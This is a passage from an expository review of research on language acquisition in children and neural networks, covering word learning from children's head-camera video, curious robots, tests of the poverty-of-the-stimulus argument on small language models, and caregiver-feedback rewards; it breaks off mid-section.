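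The network mistakenly connected "hand" with sand because the adults mentioned the child's hand mainly while he was playing with sand. Counting scenes can't correct this mistake if hands and sand always appear together in them. A father could correct it at once by holding up his own hand and saying the word. Vong and colleagues estimate that one directly labelled picture is worth at least seven examples from ordinary talk.

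Unlike a child, the network read transcripts, so it never had to find the words in running speech, and it went over the same recordings many times. But it saw only separate still frames, which makes a verb like "throw" hard to learn. The network was passive, but Vong and colleagues acknowledge that it benefited from the child's activity. He turned towards things, picked them up and held them in front of the camera, and adults talked about what he was doing.

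### More children, and harder tests

A result from one child could be peculiar to one family, so Vong and Lake transcribed about 500 hours of SAYCam by machine and trained separate networks on three children. With 41 words to learn, the best networks scored 51%, 49% and 43%. The lowest score came from the data of a child whose parents often talked to each other about things that weren't in view. Training on about three and a half times as much data from the original child raised accuracy on the original 22 words only from 61.6% to 63.2%.

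In *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how often adults talk about what a child can see, using 325 hours of speech from the homes of 19 children. They used CLIP to score how well each utterance matched the video frames around it, and checked the scores against people's judgements. On average, only 12.64% of what adults said was a close match, with families ranging from about 8% to 16%. Much of the rest was about things the child couldn't see at the time, such as one parent's promise that the child would see cows when they went back to Ohio.

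Models that learn well from captioned photographs can learn little from video recorded by children's head cameras. For *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of network on 863 hours of this video. Their test covers nouns, adjectives and eight grammatical constructions, using both common and rare words. Each question has two options, so guessing scores 50%. The networks scored 53.6% and 50.5%, while the same designs trained on a similar number of captioned photographs scored 66.5% and 61.9%.

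Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to how loosely the speech fits the pictures, and they tested this by mixing up the captions. The better network's score fell from 66.5% to 64.6% when half the captions were wrong, and to 48.8% when all were. This only partly supports their explanation, because with three quarters of the captions wrong the network still scored 61.2%, well above the one trained on children's video. Even then, the captions matched the pictures more often than speech does in a child's recordings, but they were also twice as long as the average utterance to a child, and the photographs were clearer.

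Frank and colleagues tested the effect of clear vision directly, using 2,441 hours of video from 48 children, equivalent to about seven months of one child's waking life. They compared networks whose image-processing part had learned only from children's video with networks in which that part had learned from about 1.7 billion uncaptioned pictures from the internet. Everything that linked words to images was the same. On a test of 60 common objects, with four pictures to choose from, the best network with internet-trained vision scored 81.6%. The networks with child-trained vision did better than chance but far worse than the best internet-trained one.

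The internet pictures contained no language, so they gave the network no linguistic knowledge. But they may have helped it learn what counts as an object, because people tend to photograph one thing in the middle of the frame. A child might get the equivalent from months of looking before the first words, or from evolution. Frank and colleagues leave this open.

They also found that most of the speech did not help with learning nouns. An AI model judged that about 10% of the utterances referred to something visible (a human check suggests the true figure is nearer 16%). Training on those alone raised the score from 81.6% to 88.8%, while training on the rest reduced it sharply. So a learner that could tell which remarks were about the scene before it would have a great advantage. Toddlers can do this to some extent by following what a speaker is attending to, and those who are better at it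 tend to learn words faster, but none of these networks can see where a speaker is looking.

Children's progress also follows a different pattern. At one year old they recognise few of the test words, even though they have had more hours of experience than the networks. In their second year they improve quickly. The networks start to learn from very little data and then improve slowly. More of the same video is therefore unlikely to reproduce children's progress. Frank and colleagues suggest several things that might, including better memory, better attention and a growing understanding of what other people intend.

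Some researchers are trying to make up the difference by changing the learner. *Objects Before Words* (2026) describes a system that first picks out possible objects, follows each through a few seconds of video, and then matches them to the words. This design builds in knowledge about objects but not about language. The system scored 2.6 points higher than Vong and colleagues' network on 15 of the original categories.

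Others doubt that the whole approach reveals anything about children. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) summarises an argument by Bowers (2025) that these networks train too differently from children to support such conclusions. In reply, it presents a network that receives one child's video only once, in the order it happened, and still learns to link words to objects. This answers the objection about repetition but not those about vision or social understanding. *The successes and failures of Artificial Neural Networks* goes further and argues that such networks point to the importance of innate linguistic knowledge. This looks doubtful for the meanings of nouns, since better vision made such a large difference with no linguistic knowledge added, but that evidence does not extend to grammar.

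Evidence from children supports learning by watching. In *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*, Foushee and Srinivasan (2024) studied infants in a Tseltal Maya community, where adults seldom address babies. The infants knew common nouns, as well as greetings they could only have learned by overhearing others.

### Learning by acting

When a child drops a cup and hears "you dropped it", the meaning should be easier to find because her own action shows what the sentence is about. Hearing sentences about her own actions is also the natural way to learn verbs, since still frames hardly show actions.

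In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (2017), Hermann, Hill and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind put an agent into simulated rooms, gave it instructions such as "pick the red object", and rewarded it for reaching the right one. The agent learned almost nothing from reward alone, but it did learn once it also had to make predictions about what it saw and the words that went with it. In later work, Hill and colleagues found that agents handled new combinations of words better if they saw the world in the first person and had trained on more varied objects.

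Two studies from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology in Japan examine the same question with smaller systems, where each part's contribution is easier to see.

### A robot that gets rewards for curiosity

*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2025) uses a robot in a physics simulator. The robot has two wheels and an arm with two joints, like a truck with a crane. It has a 16 × 16 pixel camera and 16 touch sensors, and it can sense its arm's position. In each trial, the robot has two objects around it and 30 steps to act.

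The robot hears two voices. The command voice tells it what to do, for example "watch red pillar", and repeats the command at every step. The feedback voice speaks only when the robot has achieved one of the possible goals, commanded or not, and names that goal. "Watch" means facing an object from 6 to 10 metres away, and "be near" means facing it from closer than that without touching it. If the robot is told to watch the red pillar but rolls up to the blue cone instead, it hears "be near blue cone". It gets no reward, but it hears a correct description of what it did.

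The 17 vocabulary items are six verbs (such as "touch the top" and "push left"), six colours and five shapes. Combining one of each gives 6 × 6 × 5 = 180 commands. Tinker and colleagues trained each robot on 60 of these and tested it on the other 120.

The robot has a forward model, a network that predicts what it will see, feel and hear after each movement. A second network, the actor, chooses the movements, and a third, the critic, estimates how good they are. Training adjusts the actor to choose movements with a high value Q, which is

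Q = r + η D(q‖p) + α H + γ Q′

The first term, r, is the reward for carrying out the command. The second is the reward for curiosity, in which p is the forward model's estimate of the situation before the latest sensations arrive and q is its estimate afterwards. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the estimate has changed. If each estimate is a bell curve with a spread of 1, D is half the square of the distance between their centres. Rolling across an empty floor might shift the estimate by 0.1, for a curiosity reward of 0.005, and knocking over a dumbbell for the first time might shift it by 2, for a reward of 2. H measures how random the robot's choice of movements is, and rewarding it keeps the robot from settling too soon on one routine. The last term is the value expected from the next step onwards, reduced by a factor γ. The constants η and α set how much curiosity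 and randomness count.

The actor learns to choose movements that change the forward model's estimates, while training the forward model makes those changes smaller. Once the robot has knocked over enough dumbbells, the forward model predicts the outcome well, so the curiosity reward falls toward zero and other movements become more valuable.

Tinker and colleagues compared three settings with ten robots each. After 60,000 rounds of training, robots with no curiosity carried out 41% of the commands they had not been trained on. Curiosity about sight, touch and the arm improved this figure, and adding curiosity about the feedback voice raised it to 85.1%. In this last setting, a robot is rewarded for any action that makes the tutor say something the robot didn't expect, so it has a reason to act in order to hear language. Partway through training, the robots seemed to play, moving objects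 about without doing as they were told.

Curiosity mostly made learning faster, since the robots without it reached 80.8% when they trained for twice as long. A learner that moves at random will eventually come across most of what it could discover, and the feedback voice will name it.

"Untrained" here means that a robot had never received those 120 sentences as commands. It may have heard some of them as descriptions, because the feedback voice names whatever goal the robot reaches. Even then, the robot would still have had to turn a description of something it had done by accident into a plan for doing it on purpose.

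### What has to vary

Systematic generalisation means getting new combinations of known words right, and in these robots it depended heavily on vocabulary size. With four verbs, four colours and three shapes, and again a third of the combinations used in training, success on untrained commands fell from 85.1% to 29%, while success on trained commands stayed high.

A smaller language can be harder to learn because it gives the robot fewer examples of each verb. With the small vocabulary, the robot trained on only 16 commands, and each verb appeared in about four of them, compared with about ten for the full vocabulary. If "push left" has only gone with four objects, a network can do well by memorising those four cases. With ten, it is more efficient to learn what pushing left has in common across all of them.

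Tinker and colleagues suggest that the training a learner needs may grow with the number of words, not the number of combinations. A hundred verbs, a hundred adjectives and a hundred nouns are only 300 words, but they make a million combinations. The experiment doesn't establish this, because they always trained on a third of the combinations, so the amount of training grew with the number of combinations. To test the idea, they would have to enlarge the vocabulary while adding training commands only in proportion to the number of words.

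The robots first succeeded only with commands from their training and later began to handle new ones. They learned to push left or right, which requires the arm, more slowly than the other actions. Inside the network, the six verbs came to be arranged in the same way for every colour, though this pattern was still incomplete halfway through training.

### Learning exceptions

Children often say "went" correctly at first, switch to "goed" once they learn the regular past tense, and later return to "went". Psychologists call this U-shaped learning. Tinker and colleagues swapped the meanings of two commands to see whether robots would show the same pattern. The robot now had to go near the green pole when told "watch magenta pillar", and watch the magenta pillar when told "be near green pole". All other commands kept their ordinary meanings.

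Nine of the ten robots got better at the swapped commands, then worse, then better again. When the same two commands had their normal meanings, all ten robots simply improved. The internal patterns suggest why. Early in training the commands had no clear arrangement. By the middle, "watch magenta pillar" lay among the other "watch" commands, where the general rule put it and where it was wrong. By the end it had moved in with the "be near" commands. (The researchers show this for one robot that learned the exceptions well.)

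Many of the robots never fully recovered. Their final success on the exceptions averaged 51% and ranged from 5% to 90%. The stage of over-regular mistakes arose without being programmed, as the network learned a rule and two exceptions to it at the same time.

### An arm that learns from demonstrations

The network in the earlier Okinawa study learned more through exposure than through interaction with the world or other people. For *Development of Compositionality and Generalization through Interactive Learning of Language and Action*, Vijayaraghavan, Queißer and colleagues (2024) recorded a real robot arm as it moved coloured blocks, and paired each recording with a sentence such as "grasp red" or "put green on blue". The network learned to reproduce the camera images, the arm's joint angles and the words, without trying out actions itself or getting responses from anyone. "Interactive"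 in the title refers to the interaction between language and movement inside the network.

Five colours and eight actions gave 40 combinations. The researchers also made smaller sets of 30, 15 and 9, and trained the network on different shares of each. In the two larger sets, training on 60% of the combinations was enough for it to handle the rest well. With 40% it did badly in every set. In the full set, 40% means that each action appears with about two colours, which does little to make the network treat action and colour separately. When it failed, it usually planned a sensible movement with the wrong block, or the wrong movement with the right one.

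The network also had two non-linguistic aids: an attention mechanism, which enlarges one part of the image, and two visual memories. With training, one memory came to hold the background and the other the moving block. The researchers removed these parts and retrained the network after each removal. Its prediction errors for untrained combinations were as follows.

| Parts present | Error in predicted images | Error in predicted joint angles |
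|---|---|---|
| Attention and both memories | 0.025 | 0.012 |
| Attention and one memory | 0.051 to 0.054 | 0.016 |
| Both memories, no attention | 0.066 | 0.017 |
| None of them | 0.096 | 0.024 |

So the network recombined words more easily when its vision separated the block from the table. This result and Frank and colleagues' result with internet-trained vision, which comes from a very different kind of system, both suggest that part of what looks like a language problem is a vision problem.

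These errors are in imagined movements that the arm never carried out. Each plan took several minutes to compute. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues warn that a one-pixel mistake could put the real gripper several centimetres off.

Tinker and colleagues credit learning by acting for the difference between the two robots. The arm's success on new combinations rose only from 57% to 71% as its vocabulary grew, even with 80% of combinations in training, while the curious robot reached 85% after training on a third. But the robots also had different bodies and tasks, and the curious robot's vocabulary had more than four times as many combinations, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of acting. A fairer test would give a second robot the complete record of a curious robot's trials, including the voices, and let it learn from that without moving. Acting itself would matter if the second robot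 did worse, whereas equal performance would mean the benefit comes from the experience the curious robot collected. Every robot in the curiosity study acted, so the study can't tell us which is true.

### Does language need grounding?

Some researchers hold that a system can't understand words unless it has connected them to perception and action. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues note that large language models learn from text, without access to the sensations and movements that go with it. *Consensus Paper*, a joint statement on situated and embodied language acquisition, argues that the brain systems for moving, sensing and feeling take part in understanding words, and that physical experience gives a child something to anchor a new word to. It acknowledges that the experiments mostly use single words in artificial tasks, and that researchers haven't found the effects in younger children,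 in some cases because they haven't looked.

Language models can be fluent without a body, so grounding isn't necessary for fluency. They also learn a good deal about how meanings relate. Frank and colleagues compared people's ratings of how closely pairs of nouns are related with the similarity of the words' vectors. Vectors from a network that had learned only which words occur near each other correlated with the ratings at 0.45, while those from a network trained on the same speech to link words to images correlated at 0.31. But the images still helped to predict the ratings after the researchers controlled for the text.

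There is less evidence that training with images improves a model's language as a whole. Lin and colleagues tested the language part of their networks before and after training it together with images. Its results on grammar and word meaning generally did not improve, and in one of the two designs they got clearly worse, even when the captions fitted the pictures well. As the researchers suspect, this might be due to current methods rather than grounding itself.

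Following instructions in a physical world is a harder test of the view that grounding is unnecessary. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues themselves point to language models that have worked very well with robots in real surroundings. If a learner could understand "push" only by pushing things, a model that learned the word mainly from text should be useless for controlling a robot. In SayCan, a well-known example that Google researchers presented in 2022, the robot has a list of short skills, such as finding a sponge or picking it up. When someone mentions a spilled drink, a language model trained only on text scores how useful each skill would be as the next step. Other networks estimate how likely each skill is to succeed from where the robot is now, and the robot carries out the skill with the best combined score.

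This counts against the idea that a learner must acquire words through its own body, since the language model had learned what sponges are for without ever handling one. It doesn't show that text is enough, because the robot needs its other networks to connect "pick up the sponge" to an actual sponge. Many newer language models also train on images, many with captions, which gives them the kind of experience that Vong and colleagues' network had, on a far larger scale.

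A robot that fetches a ball needs some connection between the word "ball" and balls. Results from the language models suggest that this connection can come late, after most of the language is in place, and that it can come from other people's pictures. Children make it early. They begin to link words to things at 6 to 9 months and understand about 300 words by the age of two, most of them nouns, long before they have heard as much language as even a small language model is trained on. Seeing what someone is talking about, and learning about it by grabbing it, may matter far more for a learner with so few sentences than for a machine trained on a large part of the internet.

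## Can grammar be learned without built-in grammar?

Looking at a ball can help a child learn the word "ball". It is harder to see how looking could teach her that English allows "what did she throw?" but not "what did she leave before you threw?" Rules like this are the main support for Chomsky's argument that people are born with some knowledge of grammar. Linguists call this the poverty of the stimulus argument, where "stimulus" means the language a child hears.

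Yes/no questions are the standard example. "The dog is hungry" becomes "is the dog hungry?", and a child could explain this with either of two rules:

- Move the first "is" to the front.
- Move the "is" of the main clause to the front.

Nearly every question she hears fits both rules. They differ on "the dog that is barking is hungry", which the first rule turns into "is the dog that barking is hungry?" and the second into "is the dog that is barking hungry?" She can apply the first rule using only the order of the words, but to apply the second she has to know that "that is barking" is part of the phrase about the dog.

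Children nonetheless settle on the second rule, and nativists conclude that a bias specific to language must guide them to it.

The decisive sentences are rare. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which they make up less than 0.1% of speech to children. In a 1987 experiment, children aged about three to four and a half formed such questions correctly 38% of the time, and those up to almost six did so 80% of the time. But even at a rate just under 0.1%, 10 million words could include as many as 2,000 decisive sentences, assuming five words a sentence. The argument therefore depends on how much evidence a learner needs, which researchers can test on machines.

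Machines can learn these rules from unlimited text. Yang and colleagues wrote a test of nine sentence types that linguists have used in the argument, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got more than 90% right on every type. A fairer test limits the model to the amount of language a child receives. If a learner without linguistic biases succeeds with that amount, such biases aren't necessary. If it fails, the cause could be the missing biases or any other difference between the learner and a child.

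### Child-sized models and ordinary grammar

Small models do very well on general tests of grammar. BLiMP is a collection of 67,000 minimal pairs covering 12 areas of English grammar. Warstadt and colleagues report that in the first BabyLM competition, the best model trained on 100 million words preferred the grammatical sentence in 86% of pairs, and the best trained on 10 million did so in 80%. Llama 2, with 70 billion weights, scored 84%. People score about three points higher than the best small model. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) again found that some entries matched a 70-billion-weight Llama on these pairs but fell short of it on broader tests of language understanding.

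Another BabyLM test comes closer to the logic of the argument, because its training examples fit two rules. A model learns to answer yes to "the big dog barked" and no to "a dog barked", so it could be detecting either the word "the" or an adjective. It is then tested on "a big dog barked" and "the dog barked", for which the two rules give different answers. A score of 1 means that a model always followed the grammatical rule, and −1 that it always followed the superficial one. Warstadt and colleagues report scores of 0.26 for Llama 2, 0.47 for the best entry limited to 100 million words of text, and 0.13 for a standard design trained on the same amount. The design of a network therefore affects which rule it tends to follow, even when no grammar is built in.

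### The sentences the argument is about

Yang and colleagues trained networks on 10 to 100 million words, mostly transcribed speech at the smaller sizes. For some networks they first removed every sentence that would directly settle one of the disputed rules. Besides questions, they tested three other rules:

- **Islands** are parts of a sentence that a question word can't be moved out of, such as the clause after "before" in "what did she leave before you threw?"
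- **Reflexives** such as "herself" must refer to someone in the same clause, so "the boy said the girl likes himself" is wrong.
- **"Wanna"** can replace "want to" in "who do you want to kiss?" but not in "who do you want to laugh?"

The table gives the percentage of minimal pairs that each model got right. Guessing would score 50%. The last column is for a five-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of short word sequences and so cannot represent clauses.

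| Rule | Transformer, 10 million words, decisive sentences removed | Transformer, 50 million, decisive sentences removed | Transformer, 100 million, nothing removed | Five-gram model, 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 55.7 | 53.8 | 51.9 | 57.5 |
| Islands | 68.2 | 72.2 | 81.5 | 63.9 |
| Reflexives | 52.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 | 43.4 |
| "Wanna" | 77.7 | 84.9 | 92.1 | 73.6 |

Yang and colleagues emphasise that transformers beat chance on all four rules after training on only 10 million words of text that lacks the decisive sentences. This is weak evidence for questions, because the transformer's score falls to chance as its training text grows, and a model that can't represent clauses does better. Reflexives are stronger evidence, since the five-gram model does worse than chance while the transformer improves steadily. Children still learn reflexives faster, improving from 57.5% at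 about age four to 89.4% at six, though their tasks were different enough to make the comparison rough.

Putting the decisive sentences back made no consistent difference, so these networks must have learned mostly from indirect evidence, related sentences that don't settle the matter individually. This weakens the step in the argument that treats a lack of decisive examples as a lack of evidence.

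The results on questions also depend heavily on the test. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports near-perfect scores for the best models on its own test of moving auxiliary verbs to the front. A child who knew the rule should do well on both tests, but a network may have learned patterns that happen to pick out the right sentence in only one set of pairs.

### Questions with a missing word

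In "what did you say she bought?", the word "what" stands for the thing she bought, and there is a gap after "bought" where an object would normally go. Linguists call the link between "what" (the filler) and the gap a filler-gap dependency. A learner has to expect a gap when there is a filler and treat a gap without one as ungrammatical.

Chang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested both halves with sets of four sentences:

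| | Object present | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| No filler | I know that the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise | *I know that the lion devoured at sunrise |
| Filler | *I know what the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise | I know what the lion devoured at sunrise |

The asterisks mark ungrammatical sentences. For each sentence, the researchers measured surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability a model gives to the words that follow. They combined the four values into one score:

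score = [S(filler, object) − S(no filler, object)] − [S(filler, gap) − S(no filler, gap)]

Suppose "what" raises the surprisal of "a gazelle" from 6 to 9 and lowers the surprisal of going straight on to "at sunrise" from 10 to 7. The score is 3 − (−3) = 6. If "what" instead raised both surprisals by about the same amount, the score would be about zero. Inside an island, the score should drop, because a filler can't license a gap there.

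A standard GPT-2 network trained on 10 million words had no statistically reliable score for any construction. With 100 million words, it learned the dependency for direct objects, even with extra words in between, and showed sensitivity to one kind of island on one of two measures. It failed on islands formed by clauses with words like "before" and "after". Two stronger BabyLM entries were better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but by this score they too showed no sensitivity to the islands.

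The researchers then added 100 sentences containing such clauses, which helped only slightly. They conclude that networks lack innate biases that people have. The result is weak evidence for this, because the smaller training text already contained 4,145 such clauses. The test also had only 20 items per construction, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, looked inside a network of the same design. They searched for a direction **a** in its internal activity that represents whether a filler is present. They then took the activity **h** from a sentence without a filler and the activity **s** from one with a filler, and changed the first to

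**h**′ = **h** + **a** (**a** · (**s** − **h**))

This copies only the part of the activity along **a**. If that direction represents fillers, then after "did the teacher like" the network should predict the question mark instead of "him", as it would after "who did the teacher like".

Desai and Nair measured the change in the log odds between the two continuations. The change was about 0.8 after 1 million words of training and about 3 after 10 million. It passed 8, their threshold for a strong effect, only after about 50 million. The direction also had an effect, though a weaker one, when they moved it between questions and sentences like "the author, the teacher liked", so the network had learned something more general than a list of question patterns. But infants show sensitivity to these dependencies at about 18 months, long before they have heard 50 million words.

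Desai and Nair take this as evidence that children need biases specific to language. It does show that this network learns more slowly from next-word prediction than a child learns, but a child also has her surroundings and conversation to learn from. Yang and colleagues point out that blind children learn language too, so sight can't be essential, but blind children still handle things and talk to people. Another paper called *Mind the Gap* proposes that children first learn which verbs require an object and then learn from sentences where the expected object is missing.

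Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) argue that good test scores need not reflect knowledge of a rule. They used sentences such as "which report did you file without reading?", where one filler goes with two gaps. The second gap would normally be forbidden, but the first makes it acceptable. Chang and colleagues report that models trained on limited text failed on such cases, and Desai and Nair add that extra examples improved their performance. So the networks could learn more of the pattern, but ordinary text had given them too little evidence for it. This is good support for the poverty of the stimulus argument for these networks. Extending the argument to children would also require showing that they get no useful evidence from other sources.

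### Patterns tied to particular words

Small models are better at learning constructions, the pairings of form and meaning that the usage-based view treats as central to language. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain, 2025) tested eight BabyLM entries by hiding a word and measuring the probability each model gave it.

One test compares sentences like "it was so big that it fell over" with sentences like "I was so certain that I saw you". They look alike, but "so" is necessary only in the first, where the size caused the fall. When "so" is hidden, a model that has learned this difference should give it a higher probability in the first kind of sentence than in the second. Given a random sentence of each kind, the best model trained on 100 million words ranked them correctly 93.5% of the time, and the best model trained on 10 million words managed 85.2%. The weakest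 model did worse than chance.

Rozner and colleagues tested models on phrases like "day after day", but with "upon" as the preposition, and kept only phrases absent from the best model's training data. When they hid one of the nouns, that model gave it an average probability of 81%. The model couldn't have memorised the phrases, so it must have learned that the two nouns should match. The best model trained on 10 million words gave the hidden noun an average probability of only 18%.

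Frequency explains some of the differences. The best model handled "let alone" much better than "much less". Although "much less" is more common in the training text, only about 100 of its 765 occurrences were of the relevant kind ("he hasn't been tried, much less convicted"). The model was barely better than chance at telling figurative from literal uses of idioms. Many idioms are rare, and people also keep learning them until a late age.

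These results support the usage-based claim that ordinary language contains enough evidence to learn many constructions. They are compatible with the poor results on islands, because learners hear the "so … that" pattern but island rules concern sentences nobody says. Learners have to work out whether those sentences are impossible or just uncommon.

### Building in a head start

If general-purpose networks learn too slowly, researchers can give them biases and see which ones help. Yang and colleagues tried training a network on nested brackets before English, guiding its attention with a parser's analysis, and making it favour recent words early in training. The last two clearly improved scores on general grammar tests. None consistently helped with the disputed rules, though the parser helped with questions and reflexives, and combining brackets with the preference for recent words helped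 with islands.

A bias can help a model learn language without being specific to language. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) reports that a transformer learns better from BabyLM text when its memory for earlier words fades, as a person's does.

*Simulated Language Acquisition in a Biologically Realistic Model of the Brain* (Mitropolsky and Papadimitriou, 2025) describes a system with much more built in. Its simulated neurons are grouped into areas of up to a million, and at each step only the few in each area with the strongest input fire. Whenever a neuron fires just after one that feeds into it, the connection between them becomes 5% stronger.

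The system received sentences such as "dog runs" while neurons representing the sight of a dog and the act of running were active. Nothing marked which word meant the dog and which meant running, so the system had to use cross-situational learning, matching words to meanings by what recurred across scenes. After about ten sentences per word, it had learned the meanings and could separate nouns from verbs. It then learned its language's word order and could describe new scenes in that order. Orders that begin with the object, which are the rarest among the world's languages, took many more sentences to learn.

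Mitropolsky and Papadimitriou call the system a tabula rasa, but they fixed a good deal by hand:

- a ready-made sound pattern for every word, with words like "the" left out;
- two areas for storing words, one with stronger connections to vision and the other to movement, which is why nouns settle in the first and verbs in the second;
- areas for who is acting, what the action is and who is affected, already filled in correctly when the sentence begins;
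- areas for subject, verb, object and grammatical mood, and the wiring between all of these.

The areas for subject, verb and object are linguistic modules, even though they start empty. Mitropolsky and Papadimitriou argue that ordinary brain development could produce such a layout, but the layout would then be innate. Their system is evidence that a learner with the right starting structure and a view of the scene can learn quickly from exposure. It is not yet evidence about the two rules for questions, because it handles only simple sentences and its extension to clauses within clauses is still a sketch.

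### Languages no one speaks

Chomsky also objects that language models would learn languages impossible for humans as easily as they learn English. If so, their success with English would do little to explain why human languages are the way they are. Kallini and colleagues tested Chomsky's claim in 2024 by training GPT-2 on altered versions of English, and found that it learned real English more efficiently.

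In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with larger models. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. The table shows how much higher perplexity was than for unaltered English.

| Change to English | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | Qwen2.5, 14 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
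| Order reversed | +1.1% | −0.5% | – |
| Verb ending placed four tokens late | +8.1% | +0.2% | – |
| Verb ending placed four words late | +32.9% | +13.2% | +1.2% |
| Words reshuffled by a fixed rule | +58.3% | +36.6% | +17.0% |
| Words reshuffled at random | +83.9% | +91.8% | +39.3% |

The random reshuffling adds unpredictability, so every learner must do worse on it. Reversal and the fixed reshuffling lose no information, so a perfect predictor would score the same on the reordered text as on the original. GPT-2's 58% increase on the fixed reshuffling therefore reflects the model's own bias toward something like normal word order.

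The second and third rows show a bias that comes from splitting the text into tokens. "Four tokens late" is easier than "four words late" because the model receives tokens as input but has to infer where words end. Children don't hear tokens, so humans can't have this bias.

Jia and colleagues attribute the shrinking gaps to model size. But the larger models had also been trained on an enormous amount of ordinary text before they were given the altered text, much like an English-speaking adult learning a code based on English. The comparison therefore can't show how a large network would handle reversed English as its first language.

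Other researchers dispute what such experiments measure. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) uses rules based on fixed positions in the sentence instead of random shuffles, and still finds that models learn natural language better. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) extends Kallini and colleagues' method to more languages and finds no stable boundary between possible and impossible languages, with models often doing better on the impossible version. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that models that learn even some impossible languages cannot explain how people learn.

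That last argument works only if children would fail where the models succeed, and nobody has tested whether a child could learn, for example, reversed English. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) calls Kallini and colleagues' ranking of impossible languages arbitrary. It describes the human evidence as much narrower, showing only that the brain's language networks become less active when people process impossible structures. This suggests that people handle such sentences differently from ordinary ones, but it doesn't establish which of the altered languages a child would be unable to learn.

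## What does a conversation partner's feedback add to hearing the language?

The networks that learned grammar from text never had to produce any language. A child starts talking at about one, makes mistakes, and hears how people reply. Those replies could give her what linguists call negative evidence, which is information about what is ungrammatical. Listening alone can't give her this. If she has never heard anyone say "he goed home", that might be because it is wrong or because the occasion never arose.

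In 1970 the psychologists Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon looked for negative evidence in recordings of young children with their parents, and found that parents rarely correct grammar. They usually respond to whether what the child said is true. When one girl said of her mother "he a girl", the mother answered "that's right".

### Do parents' reactions contain enough information?

Liu and colleagues recount that from the 1980s several researchers argued that parents' reactions are informative even without explicit correction, because parents are somewhat more likely to answer a badly formed sentence with "what?" and somewhat less likely to answer it with "yeah". *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (Salhan, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that parents respond more to some mistakes, such as leaving out the subject in "want juice", than to others.

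Suppose a father says "what?" after 12% of his daughter's ungrammatical sentences and 8% of her grammatical ones, and half her sentences are grammatical. When she hears a "what?", the chance that her sentence was ungrammatical rises only from 50% to 60%. The psychologist Gary Marcus argued in 1993 that such feedback is too weak to be useful. He calculated that a child would have to repeat a sentence more than 85 times to learn from her parents' reactions whether it was grammatical.

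That calculation assumes she judges each sentence separately. If she can tell that many of her sentences share a feature, she can pool the reactions to them. After 1,000 sentences without a subject, she would have heard "what?" about 120 times instead of 80, which is too large a difference to be chance. But she has to group her sentences by the feature that is wrong, and a "what?" doesn't identify that feature.

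*Pragmatic Modelling in Language Learning* (2026) found that parents also change how often they give feedback, and how complex it is, as children grow. The parents responded to children's questions and answers by rephrasing or affirming what the child said and by demonstrating how adults ask and answer questions. This feedback concerns how to take part in a conversation, so the finding is compatible with what Brown and Hanlon reported about grammar.

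Recordings alone can't show whether any of this helps, because the same child gets every kind of reaction.

### Rewarding a network with parents' reactions

Researchers can give an artificial learner one kind of feedback and withhold the rest. In *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations*, Nikolaus and Fourtassi (2026) asked whether parents' feedback improves grammar beyond what a learner gains from hearing the language. They used a reward model, a separate network that learns from real conversations to predict how a parent would react to a sentence. Reinforcement learning then made a small language model less likely to produce sentences that would prompt a parent to ask for clarification with a "what?". The language model's own sentences became more grammatical, so parents' requests for clarification do contain some usable negative evidence.

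Liu and colleagues extended the method to four kinds of reaction. Their tiny language model has two layers and a vocabulary of at most 5,000 words. It first learned by prediction from 100,000, 1 million or 10 million words of parents' speech, without the children's side of the conversation. In the reward stage, it received the first word or two of a real sentence and completed it, and a reward model scored the result. The researchers repeated every condition with 27 combinations of random settings and took several steps to keep the model's output close to ordinary English.

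Afterwards, each model produced up to 10,000 sentences, and a classifier built for children's conversations judged whether they were grammatical. The table shows how much each reward changed the probability of a grammatical sentence, in percentage points, compared with the same model before the reward stage. The figures control for sentence length and the number of non-words.

| Reaction | What earned a high reward | After 1 million words | After 10 million words |
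|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse of the sentence pattern | The parent's reply has a similar grammatical pattern | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Clarification request | The parent does not ask "what?" | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Acknowledgment | The parent says "yeah" or repeats the child's words | +1.7 (not reliable) | +1.7 (not reliable) |
| Warmth | The parent sounds approving or affectionate | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Relevance | The parent's reply is close in meaning | −9.2 | −6.1 |

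Models that had seen only 100,000 words beforehand gave erratic results and produced many non-words. A model that can hardly form a sentence produces little that the reward can reinforce.

None of these rewards reliably improved the models' scores on minimal pairs, either on BLiMP or on Zorro, a similar test that uses words from children's conversations. Nikolaus and Fourtassi's earlier experiment had the same outcome. An idealised reward did raise the scores, so reinforcement learning can change what these tests measure if the signal is good enough. But that reward came from a network trained on the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in BLiMP and Zorro themselves, which makes the result a very generous upper bound.

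### Why some reactions helped and others did harm

The reward for reusing a pattern works even if the parent pays no attention to grammar. To compute it, Liu and colleagues label each word with its part of speech and list the pairs of neighbouring labels. The score is the number of distinct pairs that the child's sentence and the parent's reply share, divided by the number of distinct pairs in whichever has more.

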